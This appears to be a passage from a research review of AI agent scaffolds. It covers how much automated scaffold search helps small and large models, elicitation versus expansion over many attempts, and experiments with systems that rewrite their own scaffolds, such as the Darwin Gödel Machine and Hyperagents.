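Performance improved significantly in 16 of the 21 combinations of task and small model, and Yang and colleagues count seven in which the gap to Gemini closed. Gemma recovered 89 percent of Gemini's average score at 4 percent of the cost per task. Each search cost $20, which the savings cover after 13 uses on average. For Gemma on budget approval, it takes about 100 uses because Gemini was already cheap on that task. Yang and colleagues ran three searches per combination and kept the best, so the full search cost was $60 per combination.

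The gains come from repetitive work. For the budget approval task, the search added step-by-step instructions, removed unneeded tools, and added a check that stops the agent from sending the same message twice. When Yang and colleagues made the examples within a task more varied, the adapted scaffolds' average score fell from 89.1 to 68.0 percent.

Gemini wrote the small models' scaffolds, so it contributed to their success. An organisation with only the small model could not count on the same result. Gemini never received an adapted scaffold. It had little room to improve on most tasks, but it trailed Gemma by 12 points at writing website tests. Gemma's new scaffold required the tests to run successfully before the agent could finish, and the same check might well have helped Gemini.

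Whether weaker models gain more from a scaffold depends on how weak they are. Gemma gained 49 points on average, while Ministral, the weakest of the three, gained only 15, because a scaffold can supply a plan but can't make up for a model that fails at the individual steps. Strong models have less left to gain. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tested reasoning over very long inputs and compared direct answers with each model's best scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0 to 38.5 percent, while GPT-5.6-sol rose from 60 to 68. A different scaffold, OpenCode, lowered GPT-5.6-sol's score from 60 percent to 40.5, slightly below the 42.5 percent that GLM-5.3, another open model, reached in its best scaffold.

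Among very small models, a better scaffold can also add less than a larger model does. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five scaffolds with models from 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights. The smallest model scored 0.17 out of 1 in a scaffold called pi and 0.66 in Mingbird, the best of the five. The largest scored about 0.89 even in pi. The difference between the two scaffolds was 0.49 for the smallest model and about 0.08 for the largest.

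Gains as large as Gemma's are also unusual among scaffolds built for general use. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared such scaffolds, including Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, across seven models and found no average difference between any two scaffolds. For individual models, the differences ranged from −14 to +9 points, so a crossing between one small and one large model may reverse with a different pair of models.

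These comparisons are useful to someone choosing a model for a routine job, who can test both options and buy the cheaper one that works. They are hard to convert into a compute-equivalent gain, because the training compute behind many commercial models is not public, and because a small model from 2026 may differ from a large one in more than the amount of training. Its developer may have used better data or trained it on a larger model's answers.

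Comparing models on a single attempt can also understate what the larger model can do. In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), a search tuned the scaffold of GPT-OSS-20B for LawBench, a legal benchmark, and the model beat the larger GPT-OSS-120B by 16 points when each had one attempt per task. By the eleventh attempt, the larger model was ahead. After 64 attempts, it had solved 60 percent of the tasks at least once, compared with 56 percent for the smaller model.

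## Whether a better scaffold extends what a model can do

A scaffold can raise a model's score in two ways. In elicitation, the model succeeds more often on tasks it could already solve some of the time. In expansion, it solves tasks that it had never solved before, even in many attempts. A single-attempt score can't tell the two apart. In this invented example, a model averages 20 percent on four tasks, and either of two new scaffolds doubles its score:

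| | Old scaffold | New scaffold A | New scaffold B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, chance per attempt | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Task 2, chance per attempt | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Task 3, chance per attempt | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Task 4, chance per attempt | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| pass@1 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| pass@100 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Scaffold A only elicits abilities the model already has. A user with a reliable test could get much of its benefit from the old scaffold, where ten attempts have an 89 percent chance of solving task 2. Scaffold B only expands what the model can do, since no number of attempts in the old scaffold would solve task 3. For a user who gets one attempt and can't check the result, A and B are equally good.

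Experiments can't show that a model's success rate is exactly zero. A model that solves a task once in a thousand tries will fail 128 times in a row 88 percent of the time, and 128 failures are compatible with any success rate up to about 2.3 percent. Any expansion of what a model can do is therefore relative to a number of attempts. The idea comes from a debate about reinforcement learning, where some trained models did better than their untrained versions when given one attempt but lost that lead when given many. *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a benchmark for that debate, includes only problems that the original model never solved within a realistic number of attempts, and counts any later success as expansion. Some of those successes might have come from running the original model again.

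### Tuned scaffolds over many attempts

*Elicitation or Expansion?* applied this test to scaffolds tuned by Meta-Harness, an automatic search method. In each search, Claude Opus 5 proposed up to 40 candidate scaffolds. The researchers compared a fixed model in its starting scaffold, the same model in the tuned scaffold, and a stronger reference model in the starting scaffold.

Three of the benchmarks were classification or prediction tasks in which the model sees a fixed input and some labelled examples. In LawBench, the model names the criminal charges that fit a case. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, the reference was GPT-OSS-120B, and each had 64 attempts per task.

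| Benchmark (one attempt → 64 attempts) | 20B, starting scaffold | 20B, tuned scaffold | 120B, starting scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease (diagnosis) | 82.1% → 95.8% | 84.7% → 94.8% | 85.1% → 95.8% |
| LawBench (criminal charges) | 18.9% → 53.0% | 44.0% → 56.0% | 28.0% → 60.0% |
| USPTO (ingredients of a chemical reaction) | 6.3% → 28.0% | 9.6% → 32.0% | 16.9% → 35.0% |

On LawBench, where the small model's single-attempt lead turned into a deficit, most of its gain was elicitation, meaning that it more reliably solved cases it could already solve. With the starting scaffold, it solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once. With the tuned scaffold, it solved 49 of these and seven others at least once. The 49 cases account for 21.0 points of its 25.1-point gain in single-attempt score.

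The seven new cases contributed 4.6 points, so the model now solved them about two times in three after failing all 64 attempts before. That change is too large to be luck, so the tuned scaffold did expand what the model could do on a few cases. On USPTO, the seven newly solved tasks contributed only 0.2 points, or fewer than two successes each in 64 attempts, and chance could explain many of them. When the search tuned a scaffold for the 120B model on LawBench, the model's score rose from 28.0 to 38.7 percent with one attempt but fell from 60 to 59 percent with 64.

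The other two benchmarks let the model gather information as it works, and each task had up to 128 attempts. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B searched Wikipedia passages twice before answering and was compared with the larger Qwen3-32B. With both of the tuned scaffolds examined, Qwen3-8B beat the larger model on one attempt, and with one of them it stayed ahead after 128. On the hard questions, however, its coverage was 70.7 percent with the starting scaffold and 70.7 and 73.2 percent with the tuned ones, compared with 78.0 percent for the larger model. There were only 41 hard questions, so Qwen3-8B solved just one more with the better tuned scaffold than with the starting one, and Qwen3-32B solved two more than that.

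More searching did not close that gap. In one search, all 40 candidate scaffolds scored below the larger model on hard questions at every number of attempts. A later search that gave hard questions more weight raised single-attempt accuracy on them from 56.9 to 59.3 percent, almost the larger model's 59.5, but coverage stayed at 73.2 percent.

On AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate simulated phone and web applications. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort, the tuned scaffolds raised coverage of the 63 hard tasks from 82.5 percent to between 88.9 and 92.1 percent, a gain of four to six tasks. This is better evidence of expansion, although the reference, the same model at high reasoning effort, also reached 92.1 percent without any search.

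### A document that 128 attempts missed

One HotpotQA question depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The answer was in a passage about George Litto. In the starting scaffold, the model's second search repeated the original question, so the model never found the passage in 128 attempts and concluded that the text didn't mention the producer. The tuned scaffold searched for the name that the first search had returned. It found the passage in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

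Extra attempts could not fix the failure because each one repeated the same poor search. Once the model had the passage, it could answer without any improvement in its reasoning. This may be why expansion was easier to find on HotpotQA and AppWorld than on classification. In classification the input is fixed, so a scaffold mostly changes how the model uses text it already has, whereas a better search or action can bring in text it lacked.

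With a different model, the tuned scaffold's advantage lasted over repeated attempts. GPT-OSS-20B in a tuned scaffold solved 89.0 percent of the HotpotQA questions at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 85.3 percent for GPT-OSS-120B in the starting scaffold. On AppWorld, GPT-OSS-20B had solved one fewer task than GPT-OSS-120B after 64 attempts.

*ReCreate* (2026) argues that hand-designed scaffolds limit what a model can do, because the same model solves different tasks in different scaffolds. One fixed model solved 147 software issues in the best of five scaffolds, 184 in at least one of the five, and only 52 in all five. But combining the results of five scaffolds also gives the model at least five attempts at each issue. Five runs in the best scaffold would probably have solved more than 147 too, so the extra 37 issues are not clear evidence that different scaffolds extend what the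 model can do.

### A scaffold that made tasks unsolvable

*Elicitation or Expansion?* also moved the scaffold tuned on the three classification benchmarks to three new ones, with labelled examples from each. After 64 attempts, coverage was 6 to 11 points lower than with the starting scaffold. The largest drop was on Banking77, where the model sorts messages from bank customers into 77 categories.

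The tuned scaffold chose its prompt by counting the labels and measuring their average length. If there were at least 30 fairly short labels, it used a prompt that allowed several answers separated by semicolons. That suited LawBench, where one case can involve several charges. Banking77 also has many short labels, so it got the same prompt, even though each message has only one correct category. When a customer wrote that they needed a new card and lived in the United States, the model answered with both "order_physical_card" and "country_support". Only the second was correct, so the grader rejected the whole answer.

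Because the rule applied on every attempt, trying again barely helped. Coverage on Banking77 was 79.3 percent after four attempts and 80.1 percent after eight, compared with 89.7 and 91.1 percent for the starting scaffold. The model may well have been able to identify the right category, but the scaffold kept it from giving an acceptable answer.

The study used one search method, Meta-Harness, on open models with at most 120 billion weights, and its hard subsets were small. Three separate searches per benchmark gave the same general pattern, with gains shrinking as attempts increased. Allowing Qwen3-8B more model calls and searches per attempt did not raise its coverage. Still, a limit seen within 128 attempts does not prove that fixed weights can do no more, and another method might find scaffolds that Meta-Harness missed.

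### Which models gain most

Among the small open models that Yang and colleagues tested on office and programming tasks, the weakest gained least, although it had the most room to improve. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen on a long task. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and a scaffold halves the chance of an error at each step:

| Success per step, before → after | Whole job, before → after | Gain |
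|---|---|---|
| 50% → 75% | 0.1% → 5.6% | 5.5 points |
| 90% → 95% | 34.9% → 59.9% | 25.0 points |
| 99% → 99.5% | 90.4% → 95.1% | 4.7 points |

The middle model gains most even though the scaffold halves the errors of all three. Weak models may also fail to use what the scaffold offers. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both effects by separating the model that works on the tasks from the proposer that edits the scaffold. The proposers edited prompts, memories and skills, which are instruction files that an agent can load when needed. The table gives each model's score with the starting scaffold and with the scaffold edited by the best of three proposers.

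| Model | SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | MCP-Atlas (tool use) | SkillsBench (tasks with skills) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 → 8.0% | 3.6 → 4.6% | 0.0 → 5.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 → 40.0% | 25.0 → 29.3% | 4.7 → 5.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 → 42.0% | 28.0 → 35.0% | 0.0 → 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 → 68.4% | 42.4 → 46.0% | 5.8 → 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 → 76.0% | 54.0 → 57.2% | 24.4 → 27.9% |
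| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 → 76.8% | 61.0 → 64.6% | 25.6 → 31.4% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-strength models benefit most. This pattern is clear in bug repair but weaker on SkillsBench, where Qwen3-32B gained exactly as much as Opus 4.6. Taking the best of three proposers also favours lucky results, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

The records from SkillsBench show why a weak model can fail to benefit from skills. Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25 percent of its runs, compared with about 96 percent for Opus 4.6. In one run, it identified the right skill but put the request inside a larger command, and the software did not recognise the request. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus, but an AI judge found that it followed them in 35 percent of those runs, compared with 76 percent for Opus. Qwen3-32B also followed the instructions less closely as it worked. Its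 average score for following them fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, while the score for Opus fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

There is less evidence that weak models write poor scaffolds. When Lin and colleagues changed only the proposer, the average gains from the best and worst of seven models differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench. On one task, it and Opus 4.6 wrote nearly the same procedure, and either version raised an Opus agent's score from 0.67 to 1. But these proposers wrote instructions and notes, which is easier than rewriting a whole control program. Most of the average gains were also small, which left little room for proposers to differ.

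Which model gains most can depend on whether gains are measured in percentage points or relative to the starting score. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a search improved all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. GLM-5 had the largest gain in points, rising 40.6 points on AppWorld, from 44.4 to 85.0 percent. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had the largest relative gain, at 132 percent. Its gain in points was smaller than GLM-5's, so it must have started below 31 percent. The search used the "held-out" tasks as well as the others to screen edits, so the gains on them are not a fully independent test.

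Some large gains for weak models come from preventing simple mistakes or from doing the work outside the model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) examined scaffolds that other models had written to help GPT-5.4-mini answer questions about what people know and believe. The most common techniques enforced the answer format, reduced randomness, used different prompts for different questions and required written reasoning. On BigToM, one of the benchmarks, many scaffolds relied partly or wholly on fixed rules, because the wording of a question often revealed whether a character had seen an event.

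Strong models can also gain a lot from a better scaffold. On the harder GAIA questions, Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the test, had the largest gap between scaffolds. Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, and the easier questions did fit that prediction within the Claude family. Part of Opus 4.7's gap may come from the scaffolds' different tools, so it is better evidence against the prediction as a general rule than for the opposite rule.

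Claims of a fixed threshold have similar problems. Kim and colleagues had suggested that adding agents stops helping once one agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks. *PACE* (2026) notes that gains must shrink as scores approach 100 percent, that high and low starting scores usually come from different benchmarks, and that groups of agents may gain only because they use more compute. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the rule on customer-service tasks and found a single agent better at every level of ability measured. But only two of its configurations fell clearly below 45 percent, where the rule would allow a group to help. The agent that planned for the group also could not see the tool descriptions, which put the group at a disadvantage.

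### How training absorbs scaffold techniques

A developer can run a model in a scaffold, keep the records of successful runs, and train the next model on them. The developer can also reward a model during training for solving tasks with tools. Either way, the new model learns to do things the old one needed a scaffold for, so applying the same technique through a scaffold improves the new model less.

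Written reasoning is the best-measured case. When Ariel and colleagues gave models a mathematics problem without any instruction about working, practically every answer to the GSM8K problems was long enough to contain reasoning. They estimate what a step-by-step prompt still adds as

remaining gain ≈ (1 − w) × full gain

Here w is the share of direct answers that are long anyway, and the full gain is measured against answers that leave no room for reasoning. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, the formula gives (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The formula worked less well on GSM8K and failed on HotpotQA, where an answer may be long only because it is a long name.

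Absorption also hides how much strong models benefit from reasoning, because they already reason when given room to. On MATH-500, when the comparison answers left no room for reasoning, models gained about 1.07 points more from it for each additional point of direct accuracy. When the comparison answers could be any length, they gained only 0.03 points more.

Once this has happened, old prompts can hurt performance, as worked examples did for o1-preview on medical questions. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found similar losses in reasoning models and attributed them to the models' effort to match the examples' style and format.

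Training in tool use has had a similar effect on scaffolds for machine-learning work. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) compared scaffolds on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions with human leaderboards. Older scaffolds prompt a model to write a complete program, run it, return any error, and use a search algorithm to choose which program to improve next. The researchers' minimal scaffold, Malena, gives the model one long session with files, a shell and a few extra tools, and prompts it to continue when it stops.

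Access to files and a shell made by far the largest difference. Beyond that, the choice of search algorithm had little effect, and extra agents did not help. On 14 tasks, Malena won a medal in 55.7 percent of cases, compared with 45.2 percent when it could delegate work to sub-agents and 33.3 percent when three agents worked in parallel and exchanged messages. The parallel agents had to share one machine, which may have lowered their medal rate.

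Brilliantov and colleagues then gave Malena and four published scaffolds the same models, hardware and 24-hour limit. None of the four beat Malena with any frontier model. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, a more elaborate scaffold called MLEvolve did better on average, though the margins of error overlapped. Judging by the records, the extra scaffolding seems to have added so little because strong models already tried different approaches, refined the promising ones and reused earlier work. Malena's results still depend on a scaffold, but that scaffold leaves these decisions to the model.

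Anthropic describes the same process for planning and self-checking in a 2026 account of scaffolds for building whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early when it judged that its context was nearly full, so the scaffold regularly started a fresh session with written notes. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, and the engineer removed the restarts. Opus 4.6 could work for more than two hours on a job that wasn't divided into small stages, so the engineer removed that division too.

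A separate planner and a separate checker remained useful with Opus 4.6. Without the planner, the model built applications with fewer features. The checker still found serious gaps, such as a music program whose record button did not record any sound, though on easier jobs it had become an unnecessary expense. These are one engineer's observations on a handful of applications, not a controlled comparison, but they show that a component that is useless on one task can still be necessary on a harder one.

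Training a model to imitate its own scaffold can't always match the scaffold's results. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, a scaffold called Qwen3-1.7B 85 times for each competition problem, first to draft separate solutions and then to merge them in groups. It solved 43.6 percent of the problems, while the plain model solved about 31 percent. When the researchers trained the same model to reproduce this process in one pass, its accuracy levelled off near 36 percent. Training more of its weights made little difference, but a larger model, with 4 billion weights, closed the gap.

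The theoretical example is a search for a path through a network. The model only has to answer whether two points are directly connected. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached and asks the model about their neighbours until it finds the destination or has no points left to check. Without the scaffold, the model must work out the whole route itself, which may take more steps than its size and a short chain of thought allow. A longer chain of thought can remove this limit. In an experiment with a 20-step arithmetic task, a small model matched its scaffolded version once it had been trained to write out at least 19 of the steps. Larger models with longer reasoning should therefore be able to learn to do the work of more complicated scaffolds themselves.

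### Gains across model generations

If models learn scaffold techniques during training, the advantage over a minimal scaffold should shrink with each generation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared the best model in a simple ReAct loop with the best agent in any outside scaffold on SWE-bench. The gap was largest in late 2024, when scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent, and it appeared to narrow in later tests. The institute could not say whether scaffolds had become less effective, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold developers had not yet caught up with the newest models.

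Guo and colleagues report a narrower spread between scaffolds for newer Claude models on the same benchmark, but the same doubt applies to that result. Brilliantov and colleagues cite a more direct test, in which 35 releases of coding scaffolds brought no statistically significant improvement on SWE-bench with the model held fixed.

Not every comparison shows a decline in the advantage of a better scaffold. METR found no major advantage for vendors' coding scaffolds over its own with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in April 2025, or later with Opus 4 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The advantage had little room to shrink on those tasks because METR's own simple scaffolds already worked well.

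Large gains have appeared on newer and harder tasks, such as the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, where Wang and colleagues found that agents did much better when they could edit their scaffolds. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) examined whether a capable model could make up for the lack of a specialised scaffold by inventing its own procedures. Agents with the same model, task information and general-purpose tools still did better in a scaffold built for the task. The paper suggests that the specialised scaffold may help the model use its information better, or it may just lead the model to use more computation where it matters. If the second explanation is right, a general scaffold could get part of the same advantage with more computation.

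## Systems that rewrite their own scaffold

In most scaffold searches, the proposer keeps the same instructions and tools from the first edit to the last, however much the scaffold improves. A few systems edit the proposer too, so a better scaffold should also lead to better edits. If each improvement made the next one easier, a fixed model could keep improving for a long time without any training.

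### Three loops that look alike

People use the term "self-improvement" for at least three different loops. The web shop's coding agent could run any of them:

- The agent revises one patch until the tests pass. When the next bug arrives, it starts again in the same scaffold.
- A separate proposer edits the scaffold, for example by making the agent run the invoice tests. The agent gets better at later bugs, but the proposer works as it did before.
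- The proposer runs in the scaffold it edits, or can edit its own code. It might write a tool that sorts failed runs by cause, then use that tool in the next round to choose a better edit.

All three loops can raise a system's score, but only the third could speed itself up, so a rising score doesn't show that a system is getting better at improving itself.

### When gains compound

Suppose the first round of a search adds one unit of improvement, and every later round adds r times as much as the round before. After n rounds, the total is

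1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1) = (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

or simply n if r is 1.

| Rounds | Total, r = 0.5 | Total, r = 1 | Total, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 10 | 26.0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 20 | 186.7 |

Suppose the first round of search gains 1 unit and each later round gains r times as much as the one before. If r is 0.5, the total gain approaches 2 units, half of it from the first round. If r is 1, every round adds the same amount. Gains compound only when r is above 1, and at 1.2 the twentieth round alone adds about 32 units.

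A better proposer raises r, while the shortage of easy edits lowers it. A proposer can therefore improve every round and still produce smaller and smaller gains.

Evidence of compounding would need two parts. First, to show that the proposer has improved, a later proposer should achieve more than the original when both start from the same scaffold, with the same tasks and budget. Second, the gains should keep growing over several rounds with similar budgets, on a measure that still has room to rise.

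### Two early systems

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program that improves other programs. The program takes a piece of code and a way to score it, prompts a model to write several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the program its own code to improve, scoring each new version by how well it improved solutions to a test problem.

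With GPT-4, the average result on the test problem rose from round to round, and the model came up with standard search methods such as beam search and genetic algorithms. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, it fell. Letting the system rewrite its own scaffold helped only when the model was good enough to make useful edits on average.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. The Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial, which is impractical for ordinary software. The 2025 system uses tests instead of proofs. Its archive starts with one simple coding agent. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, and that agent edits its own code. The new version attempts benchmark tasks and joins the archive if it still works,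 even if it scores lower than its parent, because a later version may build on it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The final SWE-bench score is close to the 49 to 54 percent that Guo and colleagues list for scaffolds that engineers had built by hand for the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the full benchmark.

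The system could not edit every part of the process that proposed changes, because a fixed, hand-written step used the test results to determine what the agent should improve. The design also relied on the benchmark testing coding, since an agent that gets better at coding should get better at changing its own code. A benchmark for an unrelated skill, such as writing poetry, would not offer this advantage.

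### Hyperagents

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine to remove both restrictions. They combined the solver and the proposer into one program and let the proposer edit all of it, including its own code. At the start, the proposer had a shell, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It could read the earlier agents, their results and the number of rounds left.

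The models, the tests and the rule for choosing the next agent to edit all stayed fixed. The rule gives every agent in the archive the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores so far, and n is the number of working versions the agent has already produced. An agent that scores exactly m has a weight of 0.5 if it has produced none and 0.1 if it has produced four. The search therefore favours good agents without spending all its rounds on one of them.

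Each run covered two kinds of task. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, the agent writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table shows median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds each.

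| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, proposer kept fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing solution from outside the search | 0.630 | 0.348 |

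The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review greatly overstates the improvement in judgement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting agent scored zero because its replies weren't in the required format. One later agent accepted 99 percent of papers and was right 49 percent of the time. An agent could therefore score about 0.5 just by answering in the right format, so better reviewing can account for only about 0.2 of the gain.

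The same failure affects the comparison with a fixed proposer, where the median of 0.0 means that most runs never fixed the format. The failure may also have lowered those runs' robotics results, because an agent that failed a short preliminary test in either subject did not get a full evaluation in the other. Part of the full system's statistically significant advantage in robotics may therefore come from this rule.

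The full system did not do significantly better than the hand-adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it matched that version without the manual work. On Polyglot, where the older system had the advantage of being designed for coding, the score of the *Hyperagents* system rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent.

In the runs on paper review and robotics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the edits to the scaffold. It also designed the robot's reward functions, but GPT-4o, a weaker model, reviewed the papers. The paper-review result therefore doesn't show a model improving its own scaffold without outside help.

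In several runs, the proposer changed its own way of working by adding a log of scores and a file of notes for later rounds. In one run, version 55 predicted 63 percent of the decisions correctly but rejected too many papers. Version 64 was better balanced and got 61 percent right. Version 66 accepted 94 percent of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52 percent. The proposer wrote in its notes that an earlier edit had overcorrected. In the next edit, it added explicit grounds for rejection and told the agent to reject borderline papers.

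### An improved proposer in a new subject

To test whether the proposers had become better in general, Zhang and colleagues moved them to a third subject, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the proposers fixed and gave each one 50 rounds to improve a solver. They also moved the two halves of the program separately.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain | Gains in the five runs |
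|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 |
| Solver only | 0.100 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 |
| Proposer only | 0.620 | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |

This is the best evidence so far that a system can improve its own proposer. The transferred proposers did far better than the original in every run, although they had never worked on mathematics. Proposers transferred from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test. But the starting solver again scored zero because of its output format, so the transferred proposers' advantage may partly come from being better at finding and fixing that problem.

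The experiment covers only the first part of the evidence for compounding, because the proposers stayed fixed. In a second experiment, the proposers could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds. Systems that started with a transferred proposer reached 0.640 (95 percent interval 0.550 to 0.720), and systems that started from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680). The difference is not statistically significant.

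Earlier self-improvement therefore gave the system a head start that had mostly disappeared by the end. The transferred proposers had already gained 0.630 in 50 rounds without editing themselves. Running 200 rounds with self-editing allowed led to almost the same score. If the gains had compounded, the systems with the head start should have pulled further ahead.

The scores could still rise. When Zhang and colleagues gave a transferred proposer an existing hand-built grader as its solver, the test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On the whole benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, accuracy rose from 56.1 to 60.1 percent. The new grader was better mainly at grading partly correct solutions, which the old one had often marked as completely right or completely wrong.

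Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, which they think may be because the tasks and tests were fixed. They also measured effort in rounds rather than compute, and a later agent may use more model calls per round than an earlier one. A run of 100 rounds on paper review and robotics used about 84 million tokens, of which 33 million went into the edits. In paper review, a model may also have memorized some of the published decisions.

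In one experiment, the system could edit the rule for choosing which agent to modify, starting from random choice. It soon wrote versions of a well-known formula that balances choosing options that have done well against choosing ones rarely tried. The average test score over the two subjects was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the self-edited rule and 0.532 with the hand-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

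### One model as both solver and proposer

Xu ran a purer version of the third loop, in which the same fixed model used the same scaffold to solve tasks and to rewrite that scaffold. In each of five rounds, the model attempted 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks covering terminal work, a simulated phone, financial documents, bank customer service and code repair. The model then read the complete records in a fresh session and edited the scaffold's code. The new version went into use if it passed a few technical checks, such as completing a trial run. These checks did not compare its scores with the old version's.

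The starting scaffold had 49 lines. The table shows average scores on held-out tasks. The vendor scaffold is Claude Code for the GLM models and Codex for the GPT models. The GPT-5.6 Sol figure is an average over three separate searches.

| Model | Starting scaffold | Vendor scaffold | Self-written scaffold | Change from start (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 58.9% | 59.0% | +5.26 (1.4 to 9.1) |
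| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 59.6% | 60.6% | +4.95 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 54.3% | 55.1% | +1.93 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 54.8% | 37.2% | −9.23 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

The two stronger models wrote scaffolds about as good as the ones engineers had built. Much of the improvement came from basic repairs. The starting scaffold put every command's full output into the context, so a single large search could exceed the limit and end the run. All four models fixed this in the first round. Almost all of Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time, but over half of GLM-5.3's gain came from tasks it had previously finished but answered wrongly.

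Xu also tested Sol's scaffold on five benchmarks that the search had not used. It scored 12.5 points above the starting scaffold on average, but most of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34 to 90 percent because the starting scaffold had crashed on 65 of the 100 questions. The average gain on the other four was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

GPT-5.6 Luna made its own scaffold worse by misdiagnosing a problem. In the first round, it added code that deleted old messages when the context grow long. The agent then lost information it needed and kept repeating work. Luna took the repetition as a sign that the context was still too long, and over the next three rounds it reduced the amount of text kept after a deletion from 480,000 characters to 48,000. In 89 of 100 held-out runs on the simulated phone, the agent saw the user's request and later deleted it.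 The share of all runs that ran out of time rose from 6 to 31 percent.

The same contrast between strong and weak models appeared in STOP. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite another example, in which Xue and Yang (2026) let a model design its own improvement process. The process beat human-designed ones when the model was strong but lost to them when the model was medium-strength.

Strong models can also make harmful edits. After the first five rounds, Sol did two more on a new benchmark that includes many image and video tasks. Its score on those tasks rose by 10.4 points. But after the last edit, a task ended as soon as the agent sent the user a message, and some of the phone tasks require more work after the first message. The agent had solved 8 of 20 such tasks before the two extra rounds and solved none afterwards. The records for the last round included some older tasks but none of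 this type, and the model had no later round in which to detect the damage.

The searches were cheap compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine. A five-round run cost between $23 with GLM-5.3-Flash and $650 with Sol. The three Sol runs reached nearly the same score, but one cost $203 and the other two cost more than $600 each. The proposer's instructions did not mention cost, and in the two expensive runs the new scaffold changed earlier parts of the context before every call, so the provider could not reuse its stored computation at a discount.

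These results don't show whether self-editing made the proposer any better. Xu measured held-out scores only before the search, after the fifth round and after the seventh, so there is no curve from which to calculate r. Xu also didn't compare the self-editing proposer with one that kept the original 49-line scaffold while the solver's scaffold improved. Such a proposer might have done just as well.

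### Few rounds or many

Some smaller experiments by Xu give evidence on whether extra rounds help. Each search used 120 attempts, divided into a different number of rounds. The table shows scores on held-out tasks and lists two scores for any search that was run twice.

| Rounds | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting scaffold) | 73.6% | 51.7% | 44% |
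| 1 | 88.5% | 52.9% | 43% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 62.1% | 48% |
| 5 | 83.9% and 85.1% | 62.1% | 54% |
| 10 | 81.6% | 62.1% | 47% |

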